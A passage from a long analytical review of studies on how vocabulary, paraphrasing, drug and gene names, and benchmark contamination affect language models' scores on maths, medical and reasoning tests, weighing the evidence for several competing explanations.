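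*The Etymology Tax*, a self-published working paper by Orbis, gives some scores on the original wording. In a pilot on 50 unaltered GSM8K questions, Llama-3.3-70B got 90% right, about the same as on Lu and colleagues' common wording. Orbis also had a model rewrite the questions using words of Latin origin, which tend to be formal, or words of Germanic origin, which tend to be plainer. Across three models, scores fell by an average of four points with the Latin words and less than one point with the Germanic ones. Fifty questions are too few to establish any of these differences, but the results suggest that odd words lower scores more than plain words raise them. That would make sense for GSM8K, whose questions are already plain.

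Most of Lu and colleagues' scores also look strangely low compared with the pilot's. DeepSeek V3.2, a later version of DeepSeek-V3, got 94% of the unaltered questions right, while DeepSeek-V3 got only 72% right even when they were rewritten in common words. Rewriting itself could partly explain this. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing alone lowered two small models' scores on ARC by 6 to 10 points. However, *RePro* (2026), which rewrote problems from a harder maths benchmark, found almost no connection between how different the new wording looked and how much accuracy fell.

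Damaged questions can't be the main explanation either, because Llama-3.3-70B answered 89% of the common versions correctly. The Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters did hardly better than the one with 7 billion, which suggests that a problem with the test, rather than a lack of ability, limited both scores. The problem may have been the prompt or the way the researchers extracted the final number from each reply, and either could have affected the two wordings differently.

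Lu and colleagues also report, oddly, that whenever a model got a question right in rare words, it also got it right in common words. For DeepSeek-V3, this would mean that 59 questions improved and none got worse. Other studies of rewording find changes in both directions, if only by chance. Until another group repeats the experiment, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

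Besides using more frequent words, the common versions were about two school grades easier to read on a standard readability formula, and their sentence structure was slightly simpler.

Common wording in English led to higher translation scores in nearly all of 100 languages, but the researchers scored each translation by its similarity to a reference translation of the original sentence. One original sentence mentions songs from "the movie", which the version with rarer words calls "the cinematic production". Even a perfect translation of the rarer phrase will match the reference less well, so it can get a lower score.

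### Rare in general text, common among experts

"Cinematic production" is a rare expression that isn't the normal name for a film in any body of expert writing, including film criticism, but "myocardial infarction" is the normal name for a heart attack in cardiology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million words of cardiology papers contain "myocardial" 2,000 times, "infarction" 1,500 times, "heart" 3,000 times and "attack" 50 times. *F* is then about 1,730 for "myocardial infarction" and 390 for "heart attack", which reverses the ranking.

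The main weakness of the Textual Frequency Law as a guide to technical questions is that its formula works with any collection of text, and the choice of collection can change which wording scores best. If a model learned how to treat heart attacks mostly from cardiology papers, the frequencies in those papers may matter more than the frequencies in general text. The law and the specialist-wording view would then lead to the same term. Lu and colleagues used general counts, which suit GSM8K's everyday vocabulary but may not suit technical questions.

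An optional refinement might partly fix this. They ask the model to continue each text as a story, count the words in its output, and mix these counts into the frequency estimate. A model continuing a cardiology case would presumably write many clinical terms, so "myocardial" would count as more frequent. But they tried this on everyday text, not on technical questions.

The formula also counts each word separately. "A big head" gets a very high *F* because all three words are common. But *F* doesn't measure how often people use the phrase to mean macrocephaly, which probably determines whether a model makes the connection.

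### Rare words and grammatical judgement

White and Arase (2026) found in *FreqBLiMP* that better prediction doesn't always bring better performance on grammar. They started from BLiMP, a test of paired sentences that are almost identical, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They regenerated all 67 types of pair with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands, with 1,000 pairs per type in each band. Words in the most common band occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and those in the rarest band about 16 to 160 times per billion.

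As the words became rarer, the probability of the grammatical sentences fell steadily in all seven base models. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the most common and the rarest words, depending on the model. Rare words made both sentences in a pair less likely, but the models still usually gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

The losses were much larger where the answer depended on knowing something about a particular rare word. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", for example, a model must know that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. When the researchers asked models directly whether sentences like this were acceptable, accuracy on one set of passive sentences fell by 15 points. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell little and sometimes improved, because models can use the word endings even if the word is unfamiliar.

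People struggled with some of the same sentences. Three native speakers judged a sample, and for the types of pair on which the models got worse, the share of "cannot decide" responses rose from 16% to 33%. With the rarest words, the judges cited a word they didn't know in more than half of these responses. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three judges chose the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so confusing sentences explained only part of it.

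If technical questions work similarly, a rare term should do the most harm when the answer depends on its meaning. A model could ignore an unfamiliar procedure mentioned in passing in a patient's history, but it could not diagnose a child whose main sign is macrocephaly without knowing what macrocephaly is. An explanation should therefore help most when the term is important and unfamiliar to the model. This extrapolates from grammar, where the models never had to recall any facts.

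### Rewriting questions with background text

Majurski and Matuszek (2026), in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, report the most striking gains from adding explanations. For each question, they took a passage about the topic and had a language model remove whatever gave away the answer. They then used this answer-free context to rewrite the question so that it included the necessary background and stated its assumptions. Another model compared the two versions, and they discarded any rewrite that had changed the meaning or seemed to reveal more of the answer than the original did.

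The tests covered 19 models and 15 datasets, and rewriting the questions raised scores by an average of 13 points. The best-known result is from a set of chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 13.9% on the original questions and 37.2% on the rewritten ones. Putting the background passage in front of the original question gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that clearer wording helped in a way that extra information alone did not.

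The model that rewrote the questions could see the correct answers, which is a serious problem for this interpretation. Its instructions said not to reveal them, but it could still hint at them. For example, one question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals, and the rewritten version asks in which part of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers operate. The background passage says only that lasers use the crystals, so the rewriting model probably got the idea of the spectrum from the answer. The new question is clearer, since "what kind" could have meant many things, but a user who doesn't know the answer could not have clarified it this way.

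This may also explain why the gain disappeared when models had to rewrite a question and answer it in a single step. A model can't be shown the answer to a question it is about to answer, so its rewrites would have had no hints in them. Majurski and Matuszek think instead that the two tasks compete for the model's attention and that it needs to do them separately, but the lack of hints is a simpler explanation.

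The result on Humanity's Last Exam is also limited evidence for clear wording, because the background information may have mattered as much as the clarity. On those questions, and on four datasets that the researchers built from recent documents, rewriting the question did not work consistently better than adding the passage to the original question.

These five datasets were also the only ones published after the models' training data ended. Rewriting improved every model's score on the older datasets but lowered some models' scores on the newer ones. The newer questions need more reasoning, which might explain the difference. Or the models may have seen the older questions in training, and the rewriting may have helped them recall what they had memorised. Majurski and Matuszek can't tell which explanation is right.

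### Asking the same question several ways

Repeating a question in different words adds much less information than a background passage. In *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025) gave models a question along with five others with the same meaning. They had people judge the answers to 762 general questions, and they matched names to grade the answers to 5,518 groups of questions about particular people, places and things. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

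| Model | General, question alone | General, with five more | Names, question alone | Names, with five more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.5 | 81.1 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
| Llama2-70B | 77.7 | 84.4 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Phi3-mini | 68.8 | 71.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Smaug-72B | 83.6 | 72.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 |

Seven of the eight scores went up, but Smaug-72B lost 11 points on the general questions. Lauriola and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that it had already trained on some of them. The extra questions also made answers within a group more uniform. Mixtral got all five test questions in a group right more often (1,059 groups, up from 621), and it also got all five wrong slightly more often.

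A follow-up experiment with Mixtral comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. On 500 questions from several sources, Mixtral scored 73.5% without help and 79.3% when the researchers supplied similar questions from a large database. Some of these added a new angle, as when a question about whether expired yogurt is dangerous was matched with one about how long yogurt stays safe after its date. Mixtral scored 78.0% when it wrote the extra questions itself, mostly by swapping in synonyms or adding a few words. These questions couldn't have given it new facts, so the gain suggests that a second wording can help a model use information it already has. Part of the gain may have come from the prompt instead, since the researchers had looked for the best prompt for each model.

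The models are old and the questions are mostly general knowledge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models or technical subjects. But unlike following the Textual Frequency Law, using this method doesn't require choosing between a precise term and a more common one. A question can include both "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack", which keeps the precision of the clinical term.

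### Vocabulary and clarity in murder mysteries

Plain versions often have clearer sentences as well as more common words, and the clearer sentences could be what helps. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) rephrased GSM8K questions that models had got wrong, using more familiar sentence structures, and the models then got some of them right. But it rephrased only the failures, so the scores could not go down, and almost any rewording would probably have corrected a few answers.

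Orbis tested vocabulary and clarity separately in a larger experiment. Eight models read 250 murder mysteries of about 1,000 words each and had to name the killer. One version of each story kept the original vocabulary but made it clearer who each pronoun referred to and when things happened. Two other versions changed only individual words, one to Germanic words and the other to Latinate ones. The models averaged 64.2% on the original stories and 64.7% on the clarified ones, a difference well within chance. They scored 61.7% with Germanic words and 60.6% with Latinate words, and both drops were statistically significant.

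Clarification did nothing, which seems to contradict the view that added explanations help. The Germanic rewrite lowered accuracy, but this is not clear evidence against common words, because Germanic words are not always common. The rewrite turned "Detective Winston" into "Sleuth Winston" and a "bungee jumping site" into "bungee leap grounds". These are odder than the words they replaced, so the Textual Frequency Law would also predict a drop. Orbis concludes that models do best with the natural mix of English words and lose accuracy when a text moves away from it in either direction. If that is right, replacing every scholarly word with a plain one is bad advice, even though rare words do harm.

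Orbis's significance tests are weaker than they look because they treat the eight models as the sample. All eight were given the same rewritten stories, so a few bad rewrites could have lowered every score at once. In two further versions, the rewriting model could rephrase whole sentences, and the order reversed, with scores of 61.7% for Latinate words and 60.6% for Germanic ones. The difference between the two vocabularies is therefore probably noise. The drop from the original wording is more convincing because it appeared in all four versions. The clarified stories were also rewrites but caused no drop, which is some evidence that rewriting in general wasn't the cause, although a benefit from clarity could have hidden a small loss from rewriting.

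Clarification may have helped some models and hurt others. The three weakest models gained between 2.5 and 4.4 points from it, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost 5.6. Orbis did not test whether this pattern could be due to chance. Clarifying a pronoun is also different from explaining a technical term, and murder mysteries have few terms that need explaining. A definition might still help a model that hasn't learned what macrocephaly is.

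## The view that familiar names and familiar wording inflate scores

A model can get a technical question right without knowing the subject. A drug's name may hint at the answer, or the model may have seen the question in training and remembered which option was correct. Rewording the question removes the hint or makes it harder to recognise the question, and accuracy falls. On this view, the lower score is the better measure of what the model knows, because the higher score reflected knowledge it never had.

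The specialist-wording view predicts the same fall in scores, but on that view scores fall because everyday words don't bring up facts the model has learned. If so, the model should be able to reach those facts another way, as Singh and colleagues' models seem to have done when they rewrote patients' accounts in clinical language. But a model that relies on a clue in a name should give much the same answer about something that doesn't exist, as long as its name contains the same clue.

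### Endings that reveal a drug's class

Just as "-cillin" marks penicillins, "-pril" marks ACE inhibitors such as ramipril, which lower blood pressure, and "-olol" marks beta blockers such as atenolol.

Besides testing invented drugs, Mo and colleagues measured how much a model relies on the endings of real drug names. They mainly tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small model with public training data. For each of 653 real drugs, they compared the real name with versions in which a meaningless string replaced the ending, the rest of the name (the stem), or both. In one test, the model had to choose the drug's definition from four options, which were the right class of drug, two unrelated classes, and "non-existent drug". The table illustrates the method with made-up probabilities of choosing the right definition.

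| Version of the name | Example | If the model relies on the ending | If the model knows the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real stem, real ending (*p*₁) | ampicillin | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Invented stem, real ending (*p*₂) | dimicillin | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Real stem, invented ending (*p*₃) | ampiglimto | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both invented (*p*₄) | dimiglimto | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The difference *p*₁ − *p*₄ is everything that the real name contributes. The ending's share of it is

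(*p*₂ − *p*₄) / (*p*₁ − *p*₄)

and the share that appears only when the stem and ending occur together is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *p*₃ + *p*₄) / (*p*₁ − *p*₄).

The stem alone accounts for the rest. In the table, the ending's share is 88% in the first case and 13% in the second, where the whole name contributes 81%. The researchers averaged each share over ten sets of invented strings. They classed a drug by its largest share if that share was at least ten percentage points above the next largest. If *p*₁ − *p*₄ was not reliably above 0.1, they classed the drug as having no signal, meaning the model treated its name much like a nonsense word.

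*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Ai2, the developer of Olmo 3, reports little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs. For another 12% to 18%, the answers appeared to depend on the ending of the drug's name. The ranges come from two tests, the multiple-choice test and another that asked whether a drug was effective for a particular condition.

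The larger group, the no-signal drugs, does little to support the idea that scores are inflated. In the multiple-choice test, Olmo 3 picked the right definition for only 21% of them, slightly worse than guessing among four options, so its score already reflected that it didn't know them. The smaller group, the drugs for which Olmo 3 relied on the ending, provides stronger support. It was right about 74% of these and 76% of the drugs it knew as a whole, so the multiple-choice score can't distinguish the two groups. By these figures, the ending-dependent drugs supplied about 90 of the model's roughly 280 correct answers. The difference was larger in the other test, where Olmo 3 treated 59% of the ending-dependent drugs as real medicines, compared with 70% of those it knew as a whole.

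Whether those 90 answers inflate the score depends on the question. Ai2 notes that the ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, and someone who uses the name to work out that perindopril is an ACE inhibitor has the class right. But the ending doesn't show how perindopril differs from ramipril, and a reader who sees the model name the class correctly may assume that it can explain that difference too.

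The model's explanations do little to help spot the difference. When Mo and colleagues asked Olmo 3 to explain its choices for 70 ending-dependent drugs, it chose the right definition for 56 of them and mentioned the ending in only three of those answers.

They also counted how often each drug's name occurs in the training data. In the multiple-choice test, the ending had a larger share for rarer drugs, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). In the effectiveness test, the correlation was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In both tests, drugs that the model knew as a whole tended to occur slightly more often in the training data. In versions of the model saved during training, the association between endings and classes appeared before knowledge of particular drugs, which fits the same account. A model probably learns the general pattern first and the individual drugs later, if it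 meets them often enough.

The method requires access to a model's probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it to most commercial models. Larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and two versions of Gemini, matched invented drug names to the class their endings suggest more readily than the 7-billion-parameter models did. These larger models have clearly learned the endings, but they have probably also learned more about individual drugs. They may therefore rarely need the endings, though this experiment can't show that.

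### When a name misleads

The endings of drug names can also lead models to wrong answers. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but its name resembles that of naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. When asked whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, Olmo 3 described a drug that narrows blood vessels. It also credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with trial results that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib".

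In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a cruder version of this problem in traditional Chinese medicine. They asked eight models, all small or old, to list the ingredients of 220 remedies from China's official pharmacopoeia. The models often read the names literally. New Snow Tablets contain no snow, and the name of Compound Danshen Tablets gives only one ingredient, the herb danshen. GPT-3.5 tended to list only the herb in the name, and most of the other models added common herbs to it. One model listed licorice for 153 of the remedies, although only 55 contain it.

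Most of the lists were wrong, so this is better evidence that models rely on names than that names raise scores. But a lenient grader would give guesses like these some credit. "Danshen" is a correct ingredient of Compound Danshen Tablets, and a model that always answered "licorice" would name a correct ingredient for a quarter of the remedies. When Li and colleagues instead showed the models a full list of ingredients and asked whether it matched the remedy, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Giving a general-purpose model the relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised accuracy to 82%.

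### Swapping generic and brand names

Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name usually removes the clue in the name's ending without changing the drug. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this swap in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity. The resulting test is called RABBITS.

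The reported drops range from 1% to 10% and average 4%. Of the 23 models, all now old, 21 did worse with brand names when the two sets of questions were combined. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. The results for commercial models may not be reliable, because GPT-3.5 scored 97% on the original questions, well above the much stronger GPT-4o.

In a separate multiple-choice test, the larger models matched brand names to generic ones more than 97% of the time. Gallifant and colleagues therefore suspect that the models had memorised the questions rather than reasoned about them. To look for contamination, they searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from each question. They found overlaps for 99% of MedQA's test questions and 34% of MedMCQA's.

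Changing names usually lowered scores less on MedQA than on MedMCQA, even though MedQA is more contaminated. Llama-3-70B, for example, lost 2.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA. If a changed name stopped models from recognising memorised questions, the drop should be larger on MedQA. The researchers argue that contamination explains this pattern too, presumably because a model can still recognise a long memorised question when one name in it changes. They cite OLMo-1.7-7B, which was trained only on Dolma and lost nothing on MedQA and three points on MedMCQA. But this model scored just 31% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%, so it can't have memorised many of the answers and had little accuracy to lose.

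The drug's name may matter more in MedMCQA because its questions are much shorter. A MedQA case usually includes a patient's history and test results, which may be enough to find the answer even if the model gets little information from the brand name. This explanation is simpler than one based on contamination, which is hard to test if contamination can cause either a large drop or a small one.

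Rarity could also explain the drop. The median generic name in the study occurs about 137,000 times in Dolma and the median brand name about 700 times, so scores would also fall if common words help models. RABBITS can't separate the effects of a rarer name, a missing ending and disrupted recall of a memorized question.

The best sign of memorised wording in the study comes from two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra medical training. They scored 80% and 85% on the original questions but lost 14 and 15 points when the names changed, while the standard model scored 60% and lost seven. Their losses were also larger as a share of their original scores, about 18% compared with 12%, so their higher starting scores don't fully explain the difference. Some of their gain from the extra training apparently depended on the wording of the tests.

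#### Drug synonyms with and without facts

*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much drug names matter when a model is also given facts about the drugs. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on known interactions to predict whether two drugs interact, then tested it on drugs that had not appeared in training. For 556 pairs, they replaced both drugs' usual names with synonyms from a drug database.

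When the prompt gave only the drug names, the model's answer stayed the same after the swap for 73% of the pairs. Its score for telling interacting pairs from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.69 to 0.64. When the prompt also listed facts such as the enzymes that process each drug, 85% of the answers stayed the same and the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. With those facts included, even replacing the names with "DRUG_A" and "DRUG_B" lowered the score by only about 0.02.

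The names-only result shows that the model's predictions depended on the exact name. It doesn't show that the model had memorised anything, since the model may not have learned the less common synonyms. The result with added facts is more useful for judging benchmarks. If a question supplies the relevant facts, a familiar name helps a model little, so names should inflate scores mainly on short questions that test recall of facts about a drug.

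### Remembered questions

A model may also recognise the whole question from its training data. *Excess Separability* (2026), which develops a method for detecting contamination, distinguishes training text that contains a test question word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document it was based on, or a later discussion of the benchmark. Paraphrases in the training data escape searches for matching text but still raise scores. A model that has trained on several versions of a question may also cope well with a new one, so a small drop after rewording doesn't prove that it hasn't seen the question.

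The largest paraphrase study is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, the ARC challenge set and SciQ, and kept the answer options the same. They tested 34 models on all six wordings. To compare the original wording with the alternatives, they built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly choosing one of the six wordings for each question, and checked where each model's score on the original benchmark ranked among its scores on those versions.

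On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the middle half of the random versions. Five scored within that middle half, and one scored below it. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. If the original were just one wording among six, only about a quarter of models should have scored above the middle half, so the original wording seems to have an advantage. But the count is weak evidence of how large that advantage is. A benchmark has thousands of questions, so its random versions all produce similar scores, and a difference of a fraction of a point could put a model outside the middle half.

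The models ranked almost the same on the paraphrases as on the original questions, with a correlation between the two rankings above 0.9 on every benchmark. If familiar wording inflated scores, it did so by similar amounts for most models, so comparisons between models would still be roughly right even if every score were too high.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the older benchmarks. More models did better with the original wording on older benchmarks than on newer ones, but with only six benchmarks the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant. They also included some questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which developers can legitimately use to train models. Answers varied across paraphrases in a similar way for training and test questions. Memorisation should have made the two differ, unless the models had seen both equally often.

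*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* reports drops of 6 to 10 points in a much smaller test of two models on 599 ARC questions, where each model answered questions the other had paraphrased. Its author, Navarro Carranza, thinks memorisation may be partly responsible but did not check whether the questions were in the training data. The largest drop was on the easy questions, where a model should need memory least.

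### Harder paraphrases or lost memories

Paraphrases may lower scores because they are worse questions. People wrote and checked the originals, but in both of these studies a small model paraphrased them. Navarro Carranza read some of the ARC paraphrases and found that a few added or left out information.

The instructions that Lunardi and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini could also have distorted some questions. They told it to avoid negations, which is risky when a question asks which option is *not* true, and to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", although in many multiple-choice questions the options are supposed to complete the sentence. The researchers argue that the paraphrases kept their meaning because models gave more varied answers as the number of paraphrases grew, and because the first and fifth paraphrases produced the same average accuracy, but faulty paraphrases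 could produce both results. They say that the paraphrases still need manual checks.

Such errors could easily explain a drop of a few points. If 5% of the paraphrases had become unanswerable, a model that guessed on those and answered all the others correctly would lose almost four points.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) raises another objection to the memorisation account. Models sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many other cases they do the reverse. Navarro Carranza also found both losses and gains, with more losses than gains. Memory of the original question can't explain the gains, so some of what looks like contamination must be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Memorisation could still explain the surplus of losses, but only the surplus, because ordinary sensitivity should produce about as many losses as gains if the paraphrases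 are as clear as the originals. Poor paraphrases would also add to the surplus.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to link the drops directly to contamination, using 100 MMLU questions and six models. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, but GPT-4o gained 8.9 points, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29% on the original questions, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or marked its answers.

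They also replaced the name of each key person, thing or idea in the questions with a description. This lowered accuracy by 20 points in law and in ethics, but by only five in mathematics. Web searches had found the most copies of questions in science and mathematics and the fewest in the humanities, which include ethics, so the results don't support their claim that the losses were largest where the searches found the most contamination. The change also adds a step to each question, because the model must first work out what the description refers to.

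Asking a model to reproduce part of a benchmark is a more direct test of memory. In one version, the researcher hides a wrong option and asks the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to work out from the subject matter, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the question. Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models, which did this for an average of 14% of 513 MMLU questions. Their headline figure of 72.5% also counts questions in which a model restored a missing word, which a good reader can often do from context.

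*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used the hidden-option test on the newer models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three reproduced options from existing benchmarks much more often than options from newly written questions, which they could not have seen. They also guessed some of the new options correctly, probably because those options followed a pattern, so the test slightly overstates memory. But the gap is good evidence that recent models remember some of the wording of public benchmarks. It is unclear how much this raises their scores, since a model that remembers a question may also know the subject well enough to answer it however it is worded.

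## The view that wording matters less as models master a task

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that sensitivity to wording is mostly a sign that a task is still too hard for a model. The three views so far all treat it as a lasting feature of language models, though they disagree about its cause. In Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view, a question that is truly easy for a model stays easy in any wording. They think researchers keep finding that models are sensitive to wording because most of the tasks tested are ones on which models still make many mistakes.

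If this view is right, wording effects should disappear in each subject as scores approach 100%, and effects found in small and old models may not apply to current ones. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness separately, and that a very high score suggests a model is ready for reliable use on that task.

### Twenty-four versions of each question

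They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset was IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The others were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU, RewardBench (choosing the better of two answers), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt template, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise: none, spaces replaced by tabs or similar characters, and a random string at each end of the prompt.

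The main measure was output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under all 24 versions. A question counts as consistent even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, and consistency rose with accuracy. In a linear fit across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

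Even a good model can look unstable on such a strict measure, so the researchers compared the results with a random baseline. The baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question and that its results are independent across configurations. A model with 96% accuracy would then get a question right all 24 times with probability 0.96²⁴, or about 0.38. At 80% accuracy, the probability falls to about 0.005. Real models were much more consistent than the baseline. On IMDB, it predicted a consistency of 33% to 54%, and the models reached 81% to 94%.

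This baseline is easy to beat because real questions are not equally hard. A model that firmly knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest will be consistent on at least 80 questions, while the baseline predicts almost none. Beating it shows that a model's errors are concentrated on particular questions, but those errors could still depend on wording.

The same example suggests a less interesting explanation for the correlation. If a model always gives the same answer to questions it can solve and varies its guesses on the rest, consistency will closely follow accuracy however the prompts are worded. Some answers would change even with identical prompts, because temperature adds randomness. Guesses also agree more often when there are fewer options, and questions in the two easiest datasets have only two possible answers, while those in MMLU-Pro have up to ten.

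Accuracy predicts consistency less well when two models score about the same on a dataset. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

The researchers also looked at existing results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that includes older commercial models such as GPT-4o. It measures robustness by how much a model's score on each question varies. Easier datasets again tended to have steadier scores. But on the financial questions in FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B had both the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, because a model's scores vary little when it gets nearly every question wrong.

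### What the experiment shows about technical terms

A language model reworded the prompt template once for each dataset, but the questions kept their original vocabulary, so none of the 24 configurations resembles replacing "macrocephaly" with "a big head". The new template had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the six datasets, which is reassuring only about the wording of instructions.

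The other changes are also a poor guide to the effect of plain language. A model can ignore a random string at the start of a prompt, but it needs the phrase "a big head" to make the diagnosis. Coping with noise and connecting an everyday phrase to medical knowledge may be quite different abilities.

Keeping the questions the same also weakens the researchers' case against contamination. They argue that a contaminated model would often do well on the original prompt and badly on the variations, and they saw few such cases. But a model that had memorised an MMLU question could recognise it in all 24 configurations. Memorisation would then raise both accuracy and consistency, producing the same correlation as mastery.

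The researchers left commercial models out of the new experiments because of cost. They also told the models they tested to give only a final answer, so the results may not apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

### Random and directional changes

Output consistency measures how often answers change, but not whether they get better or worse. The table shows two invented models that each answer 100 questions in both a specialist and a plain version.

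| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in both versions | 70 | 70 |
| Same wrong answer in both versions | 10 | 10 |
| Right only in the specialist version | 10 | 20 |
| Right only in the plain version | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the specialist version | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the plain version | 80% | 70% |
| Output consistency | 80% | 80% |

Model A's answers change at random between wordings, and the changes cancel out. Model B's changes all go from right on the specialist version to wrong on the plain one, so it has a wording effect of 20 points. Both models have an output consistency of 80% and an average accuracy of 80%, so they would be the same point on a graph of consistency against accuracy. A benchmark in specialist wording would also make Model B look closer than Model A to mastering the task.

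Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' models behaved like Model A. No type of change had more than a tiny effect on average accuracy, and the researchers describe the changes as arbitrary noise. By contrast, rewording questions in Singh and colleagues' patient voices lowered the accuracy of all 12 models, and Lunardi and colleagues' paraphrases lowered most models' scores while leaving the rankings nearly unchanged.

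*Same Question, Different Answers* found that consistency improved with ability but the average loss did not shrink. It tested 13 models on validated paraphrases, with randomness turned off. The table shows the Qwen3 models' results on 989 GSM8K questions, in percent. The last column is the share of questions that a model got right in every wording or wrong in every wording.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Always right or always wrong |
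| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 62.7 | 58.3 | 52.5 |
| 1.7 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 8 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 79.2 |
| 14 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 82.8 |
| 32 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 83.5 |

The larger models were much steadier, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict, but they lost as much accuracy as the smaller ones. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and still lost more than four points.

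Faulty paraphrases could explain much of this loss. Human checkers confirmed that 92% to 98% of a sample, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing as the original, so a few percent may not have. Even a strong model can't reliably answer a question that is missing a number or a condition. And when a model already scores near 100%, any disturbance will mostly lower its score, because there are few wrong answers left to correct. A loss is therefore weaker evidence of a specific problem with plain words when the model is strong than when it is mediocre, unless a neutral paraphrase causes a smaller loss.

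### Two tests that found no effect

In two studies of recent models, a change of vocabulary made no detectable difference. Both gave the models access to the relevant facts.

#### Real and invented gene names

*LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simulations of invented organisms whose genes switch each other on and off. A model can experiment by blocking or boosting genes and seeing how three traits respond. It must then predict the traits after a change to two genes at once. Its score is the share of traits it predicts to within 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

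The genes had invented labels such as G001 in one version and the names of real human genes, such as TP53 and BRCA1, in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1 worked on 20 organisms at each of two levels of difficulty, with both kinds of name. Half of the prompts allowed the use of biological knowledge, and half stated that it was irrelevant. Over the 320 sessions, none of the eight comparisons between real and invented names showed a measurable effect, and the largest difference in average score was 0.058.

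The researchers assigned the real names at random, so the gene called TP53 had nothing in common with the real TP53. A familiar name could therefore mislead a model but not help it, whereas a specialist term in a medical question is useful because the model has learned facts about it. The result shows that these models can reason about unfamiliar labels when they can gather the facts themselves. This agrees with *ColdDDI*, where drug names mattered little once the prompt listed facts about the drugs.

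The test could also have missed a fairly large effect. In a similar test with 20 pairs of organisms, the researchers say they could not rule out differences of about 0.15. At medium difficulty, a program that ran no experiments and gave the same prediction every time scored 0.63, so most of the scale doesn't measure skill. In November 2026, the researchers added a note that software faults affect some of the paper's results.

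The test also does not show that mastery removes the effect of names. The names made no measurable difference on the medium organisms, where the models scored about 0.9, or on the hard ones, where they scored about 0.6.

#### Plain questions about clinical trials

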